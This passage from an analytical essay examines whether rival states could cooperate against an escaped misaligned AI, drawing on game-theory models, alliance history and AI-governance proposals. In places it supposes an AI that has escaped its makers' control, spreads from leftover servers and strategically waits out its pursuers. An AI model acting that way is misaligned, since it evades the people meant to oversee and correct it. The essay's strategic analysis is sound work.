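Another of their examples shows how fear of a rival can outweigh fear of the AI. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that if it refrains, there is a 20% chance that China will build it and either lose control or dominate the United States. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the United States builds, because 10% is the smaller risk. If domination is less bad, the answer can change. If China's project also carried a 10% risk of losing control, the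 20% would be a 2% chance that China loses control and an 18% chance that it dominates the United States. The United States should then build only if it considers domination more than 44% as bad as loss of control.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) contains a more detailed calculation. It is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. In the model, each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe. A state that wins safely gets 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything. Both states lose C in a catastrophe.

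With W = 1 and little uncertainty about what it takes to build a superintelligence, two equally capable states that both pause each have an even chance of winning safely, for an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to 82%, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). Racing is worse than pausing only if C is above about 1.6, so mutual restraint is stable only if a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

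Pausing is much harder to justify if the rival is already racing. A state that pauses alone wins only 18% of the time, and the overall risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 12%, because the racing rival usually wins. Pausing alone makes sense only if C is above about 8.9. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a trust dilemma like Katzke and Futerman's. The table gives these thresholds under other conditions, calculated from Roussel and colleagues' formulas.

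| Two equally capable states | Mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing alone pays if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

With W = 1, losing to a rival is worth 0, so a C of 0 means catastrophe is no worse than a rival's victory. A state that believes this will always race. Mutual restraint requires states to consider catastrophe much worse than defeat by a rival. Allies would have to believe the same to fight an AI at nearly full strength.

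Restraint can also fail when the rivals are unequal. If one state would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, and C is 2, the leader does better by pausing, whatever its rival does. The laggard races anyway, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation subversion. In a fight against an AI, a weaker ally might likewise use its partner's caution to catch up.

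The 15% risk is a judgement drawn from surveys. In one, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes such as extinction. Median forecasts of extinction itself are often around 5%, and at that risk the threshold for mutual restraint rises from 1.6 to about 2.9. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimate of C is rising, citing expert statements, polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. These are better evidence of concern among researchers and voters than of what a government would sacrifice, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

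Neither analysis includes an enemy. In both, a state prevents the catastrophe by holding back. By contrast, allies fighting an escaped AI have to spend effort and can lose even if everyone cooperates. They can also free-ride on each other's effort, a problem that a mutual pause does not create. The models are therefore weak evidence of how hard allies would fight, but they support the idea that a shared danger overrides rivalry only when each side fears it considerably more than it fears the other.

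### Rivalry grows as victory looks safer

The balance between these fears can change during a fight. In the reserve example, suppose S is four times V and neither ally threatens the other's survival. Rivalry should then do little harm, but each ally still commits less of its strength as the enemy weakens.

| Enemy's strength (each ally has 1) | Share each ally commits | Chance of defeat | Chance of defeat if both commit everything |
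|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86% | 70% | 67% |
| 1 | 78% | 39% | 33% |
| ¼ | 61% | 17% | 11% |
| ¹⁄₁₀ | 47% | 10% | 5% |

Allies have more reason to hold back against a weak enemy, because they will probably win anyway and their effort is more useful in the contest that follows. When the enemy is strong, extra effort does a lot to save an ally, and the spoils are a distant prospect. Holding back doubles the chance of losing to the weakest enemy in the table but hardly changes the odds against the strongest.

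This is a bad pattern for a fight against software that could spread again from a few forgotten servers. The allies would need to keep searching after the danger seemed to be over, just when each had the most reason to restart its data centres and begin work on a successor. An AI that understood this might stop attacking and wait.

The coalition against Napoleon behaved similarly in early 1814, slowing down when he seemed nearly beaten and reuniting after his victories. A defeat can restore allies' unity, but only if they survive it and get another chance.

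Before a fight, cooperation can become harder as time passes. Roussel and colleagues' model has a single round, but they expect that in a longer race a pause would make sense only until getting ahead of the rival became worth more than further safety work. States might therefore hold back while superintelligence seemed distant and abandon their restraint as it came within reach. If an AI then escaped, the alliance would begin just after its members had been racing each other, and before many of their leaders were convinced that the danger was real. Cooperation would be easiest after the AI had frightened everyone but before anyone thought the AI was losing.

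## Can allies settle the division before they win?

In the contest models, a division that both allies could rely on would undo the harm that expected rivalry does, because neither would lose part of its share in a later fight or need a reserve to defend it. This works only if the allies believe in the agreement while the war is still on, and non-binding promises made little difference in the Munich laboratory. Allies therefore need terms that both accept now and that the stronger one will still want to keep once the enemy is gone.

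### Reaching terms and keeping them

Political scientists often argue that states keep agreements when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other for cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states must first choose which agreement to keep. Usually several possible agreements would leave both sides better off than having none, but each side prefers a different one.

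In Fearon's model, two states can sign either of two deals. Each holds out for the deal it prefers, and both go without the benefits of cooperation until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which either can gain by cheating until the other notices and permanently stops cooperating.

A long future makes an agreement easier to keep, because a state that cheats has more to lose. It also makes each state's preferred deal worth more, since the advantage lasts longer, so both states hold out longer. If neither gives in at the outset, the average wait for an agreement is (x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]) years. Here x is what the first state gets each year from the deal it prefers, y is what it gets from the other deal, r is the yearly rate at which both discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal. In Fearon's example, x is 1,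 y is 0, each state loses 5 a year, r is 10%, and the average wait is a year. The other figures in the table use his formula with different assumptions.

| Yearly discount rate | Wait if each loses 5 a year | Wait if each loses 50 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 5% | 2 years | 10 weeks |
| 2% | 5 years | 6 months |

Allies in a desperate war are in the right-hand column, and victory moves them to the left, which is a good reason to bargain early. But if the allies think that whoever controls the next powerful AI will control it for generations, they will value the future almost as much as the present, and the wait for a deal gets longer in both columns. The model allows only two deals, though, and Fearon acknowledges that when states can offer any compromise, it is theoretically unclear whether valuing the future this much still delays agreement.

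Lopsided deals are harder to keep, because the state with the smaller share has less to lose by cheating. Suppose cooperation yields 1 a year to be divided, a cheater earns 1.5 a year until its partner notices, and each side loses 0.5 a year once cooperation collapses. With a discount rate of 10%, Fearon's condition implies that an equal split can survive if cheating goes unnoticed for almost seven years, while a 90/10 split survives only if the partner notices within about three and a half years. The calculation assumes the partner can still retaliate. An ally that secretly finished a controllable superintelligence might be impossible to punish, so its partner would have to detect the project before it was complete.

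Fearon also notes that states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal that neither side expects to last. They may sign something vague instead, which is one way to read the loose wording on Poland at Yalta. He cites studies of trade, finance and arms talks in which states got stuck over the terms more often than over fear of cheating. This is encouraging, but researchers mostly study negotiations that governments took seriously, so their studies rarely include cases in which fear of cheating prevented serious talks. Dividing control over AI could easily become one of those cases.

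### When one ally outgrows the deal

Suppose two equally strong allies agree to split spoils worth 100 evenly. If they fight instead, each loses 20 and the winner takes everything. A fight is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each, so both prefer their half. Then they beat the enemy, and ally A comes out with its factories intact and an 80% chance of winning a fight against B. Fighting is now worth 80 − 20 = 60 to A, more than the 50 it would get under the agreement.

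| A's chance of winning a fight | What a fight is worth to A | Shares for A that both prefer to a fight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 30 to 70 |
| 60% | 40 | 40 to 80 |
| 70% | 50 | 50 to 90 |
| 80% | 60 | 60 to 100 |
| 90% | 70 | 70 to 100 |

A will accept half until its chance of winning a fight passes 70%. That limit depends on the cost of fighting, and would rise to 90% if a fight cost each side 40. Allies can therefore protect a fixed division by making a fight more costly or by limiting how much stronger either can become than the other. They can also arrange for each to hold something the other wants, as the Soviet and Western armies did when they exchanged German territory for access to Berlin.

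The allies could also let the shares change. Fearon mentions that some international agreements schedule their own renegotiation. But a share that follows strength rewards an ally for coming out of the war strong, which is why allies keep a reserve. A share that followed contributions to the war would reward effort, as in Boudreau and Sanders' model. The allies would then need to agree on how much each had contributed, and the stronger one could still refuse to give the other its share.

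The weaker ally may not wait for that refusal. As in Phillips and Wolford's model, it may prefer to fight while its chances are still good, and a longer future makes this more tempting. Tingley tested this idea in *The Dark Side of the Future* with 72 students, using a model that Fearon published in 1995. In each round, one player proposed how to divide a resource. If the other player rejected the proposal, a lottery decided who got the whole resource in that round and every later one, and each player lost a fifth of one round's resource. The proposer's chance of winning rose from 30% in the first round to 70% afterwards.

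After each round, the game had a 30% chance of continuing for half of the students and a 70% chance for the others. When the game is likely to be short, the model predicts peace, because the responder should accept a first offer of 73% of the resource. When it is likely to be long, the responder should refuse even an offer of the whole first-round resource, because refusing is worth about 2.1 times one round's resource and accepting is worth about 1.6 times.

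Once the students had some experience of the game, they rejected 51% of first offers when the future was short and 63% when it was long. A gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Among offers of at least half, the gap was wider, 45% against 61%. The effect was in the predicted direction but modest, and about half of the bargains failed even where the model predicts peace, partly because proposers in the short games offered only 63% on average. The experiment supports the claim that a long future makes a coming shift of power more dangerous, but not the model's prediction that a short future guarantees peace and a long one guarantees war.

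### Can institutions bind the strongest winner?

A state that wins a great war gains what Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, calls a "windfall" of power. It can dominate the other states, abandon them to their disputes, or build a lasting order that they accept. To gain their acceptance, it has to ease the weaker states' fears that it will dominate or abandon them.

Ikenberry argues that the leading state can settle the division by joining institutions that limit how and when it may use its power. In return, the weaker states commit themselves to an order that suits the leader. The leader gives up some immediate gains for an arrangement that may outlast its lead. The weaker states know that their losses are limited and that the leader's advantage need not be permanent. In the power-shift example, such an order would stop A from turning an 80% chance of winning into 60% of the spoils.

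Ikenberry argues that Britain began to use this strategy in 1815, and that the United States took it much further after 1945 through the United Nations, the Bretton Woods institutions and NATO. He expects it to work best when the winner is much more powerful than the other states and the states involved are democracies. He thinks it also helped to end the Cold War. In his view, Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany in NATO partly because the West's institutions made Western states less likely to take advantage of the Soviet Union.

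Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises the book but doubts that institutions limit a dominant state's power. He argues that an institution cannot bind a strong state that controls it, and is too weak to bind one that does not. He thinks the Western allies stayed together because they trusted American intentions. Glaser (2019) agrees that a powerful state cannot bind itself when the stakes are high enough. He adds that the order the United States built after 1945 left out the Soviet Union, so it is poor evidence about how rivals can cooperate. This second objection is more serious for an alliance that includes both the United States and China.

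Robert Jervis partly defends institutions in *Institutionalized Disagreement*, an exchange of letters. He concedes that they rarely stop a major power at the moment of decision, but argues that they affect which options it has by then. NATO met many of West Germany's needs for security and status, which is much of the reason Germany has no nuclear weapons. The armed forces of Britain, Germany and the United States disliked chemical warfare and neglected it between the wars, so chemical weapons were less attractive to their leaders in the Second World War. In the same exchange, Henry Nau replies to Ikenberry that, on Ikenberry's own evidence, the balance of power and the kinds of states involved explain more than the institutions do.

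Jervis's argument is the most useful one for allies who distrust each other. It suggests that they should spend less time promising not to use a decisive advantage and more time making sure that neither has one ready. Allies fighting an AI could, for example, put their best chips in data centres that need both governments' permission to run. Neither could then use those chips on its own to start training a successor the day after victory.

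In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), Ikenberry weighed his theory against the Iraq War, the rise of China and what he called the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the post-1945 order. A leading state's attack on institutions it had built is evidence for Schweller's view. Still, the order had lasted about seventy years, and an ally deciding how hard to fight might be satisfied with far fewer. The United States and China do not meet Ikenberry's conditions, since they are not both democracies and neither is overwhelmingly ahead.

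Most proposals for dividing the gains from AI aim to prevent a race. They are less specific about what would happen after allies had beaten a misaligned system.

### Sharing the money

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out the best-known plan for sharing profits in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company would sign a contract now to give away part of its future profits if they became enormous, for instance more than 1% of the world's economic output, which is currently over a trillion dollars a year. Signing costs a company little while such profits are unlikely, and courts could enforce the contract later. No leading AI company is known to have signed one.

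OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned anything above that to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it removed the cap, and the non-profit received about a quarter of the company's shares instead. The non-profit may do better this way, but OpenAI changed the division before it owed the non-profit any payment under the original terms.

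A windfall clause could remain in force after a misaligned AI is defeated if the company and the courts were still working. But the clause covers only money. If a government took over the company's models in an emergency, the clause would not oblige that government to give a rival state access to them.

### One project, jointly owned

Allies could instead build the successor together, so that neither has to trust the other with it. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed that only one international institution be allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. Neither the United States nor China has taken up the idea.

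Companies might also resist building a joint AI system. stefan.torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, warns that separate AI systems could fail to reach a bargain and end up in a catastrophic conflict, even if each did what its makers wanted. Developers could prevent this by building one joint system or several compatible ones. He thinks a joint system is better for the world but that developers have at least weak reasons to prefer separate ones.

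The victors of 1945 tried something like this with the atomic bomb. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activity. The United States would destroy its bombs, but only after the authority's controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Either order would have left one side exposed while it waited for the other, and the talks failed. Allies who had just beaten an AI would face the same problem if only one of them held the most advanced models. A joint project that started before the fight would avoid it.

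The owners would also have to decide whose interests the system served. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies this for owners who hold different beliefs about the world. It calls a policy efficient if no other policy would make one owner better off without making another worse off, each by their own estimate. If the owners share the same beliefs, an efficient system can give each one's interests a fixed weight. If they disagree, it must multiply each owner's starting weight by the probability that this owner had assigned to what the system has since observed, so influence moves towards whoever predicted better.

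In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot divide a cake, and each values half of it at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Critch and Russell prove that no robot with fixed weights can offer both of them that much.

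The same method could help two blocs sign an agreement despite disagreeing about how dangerous AI is, because each would expect events to prove it right and its share to grow. But repeated small disagreements can give one bloc nearly all the weight. Suppose one bloc gives each of a series of yes-or-no forecasts a 60% chance of coming true and the other gives each 40%. If the first bloc is right on two more forecasts than the other, it has 2.25 times the other's weight, and the robot in the cake example stops splitting once one owner's weight is more than twice the other's. If 60 of 100 such forecasts go the first bloc's way, the ratio is about 3,300 to one.

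The losing bloc would by then get almost nothing and have a strong reason to break the agreement. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the owners must remain willing to uphold the contract after their implicit bets are settled. Their model also assumes that the owners leave the system alone once it is running, but governments would still have armies and engineers they could use to interfere with it. An efficient contract could thus create the shift that makes fixed shares hard to keep. Allies could limit how far the weights move and accept a less efficient system that both were more likely to leave in place.

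### A leading coalition that offers a share

Dario Amodei's plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) starts with one side winning. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and deny rivals the hardware they need to keep up. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually even its adversaries would be better off accepting the same offer than continuing to compete.

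This could work as long as the coalition wanted to be generous. But in the power-shift example, the offer would come when A already had a 90% chance of winning a fight, and B would have to accept any share, however small. A rival that foresaw this would value the promise at whatever it expected the coalition to give freely. Unless it trusted the coalition a great deal, it would do better to prevent the lead.

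Amodei's next statements did little to reassure rivals. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he defended limits on chip sales to China and wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he still wanted to keep advanced chips from China, though he also warned that democratic governments and AI companies might abuse powerful AI. The more cautious pace he urged in November 2026 would allow more time to negotiate a division, but rivals would still need to know what share they would get.

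The plan treats China as the opponent, so it offers no terms for the two sides to fight an AI together. If they had to do so while the plan was still in place, China would have good reason to keep a reserve.

### A treaty to halt development

MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs and the research most likely to lead to superintelligence. Because the members would not trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

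The agreement's drafters concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. They also expect that better training methods could weaken its limits on computing power. An ally that secretly found such a method could get ahead without owning a suspicious number of chips.

A halt removes the most dangerous prize while it lasts, and both sides can comply without first agreeing who will lead. But it is meant to last only until AI can be developed safely, and the members would then have to decide who builds first. If they expected the halt to end soon, each would use the time to prepare for the restart. Fearon's argument suggests that they should settle the terms of restarting while the restart is still distant and they still fear the danger.

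A treaty signed before any AI escaped would not automatically cover the period after a victory over one. The members could extend it, as the four powers did at Chaumont when they made their wartime alliance last for 20 years. The treaty's inspectors and chip registers would already exist, which would make it much easier to see whether an ally had kept some of its data centres out of the fight. An alliance formed only after an escape would have to set up inspections and registers during the emergency.

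### A treaty that an AI enforces

Human institutions struggle to bind a state that has become stronger than all others. Carl Shulman's *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (2009) considered whether AI systems that both sides trusted could enforce an agreement between them. Allies might build such a system together, inspect it, and give it the power to stop either from breaking the terms. A later shift in strength between them would then matter much less, because neither would be stronger than the enforcer.

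*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines how long such an arrangement could last. Computers can store detailed goals and correct copying errors almost perfectly. AI systems pursuing those goals could be checked against the stored originals and replaced if they drifted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution that worked this way and gave it the means to defend itself, it could carry out its instructions for millions of years. Those instructions could include a division of the spoils.

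An incorruptible enforcer would solve the commitment problem but make the bargaining harder. In Fearon's model, states hold out longer when a deal will last longer, so the stakes are highest when the division is enforced forever. Any mistake in the terms would also be permanent. The allies could instead ask for an enforcer that lasts 30 years or one that lets them amend the terms if both agree.

Nobody has built an AI that could enforce the division, and researchers cannot yet verify that a powerful system has the goals its makers intended. Each ally would also have to check that the other had not hidden instructions in it. Of the proposals here, an AI enforcer would best cover the years after a victory, when the stronger ally is most tempted to demand more. But the allies would have to set it up while fighting an AI that had escaped its makers' control. If they could build an AI they both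 trusted, they would probably want to use it against the enemy first.
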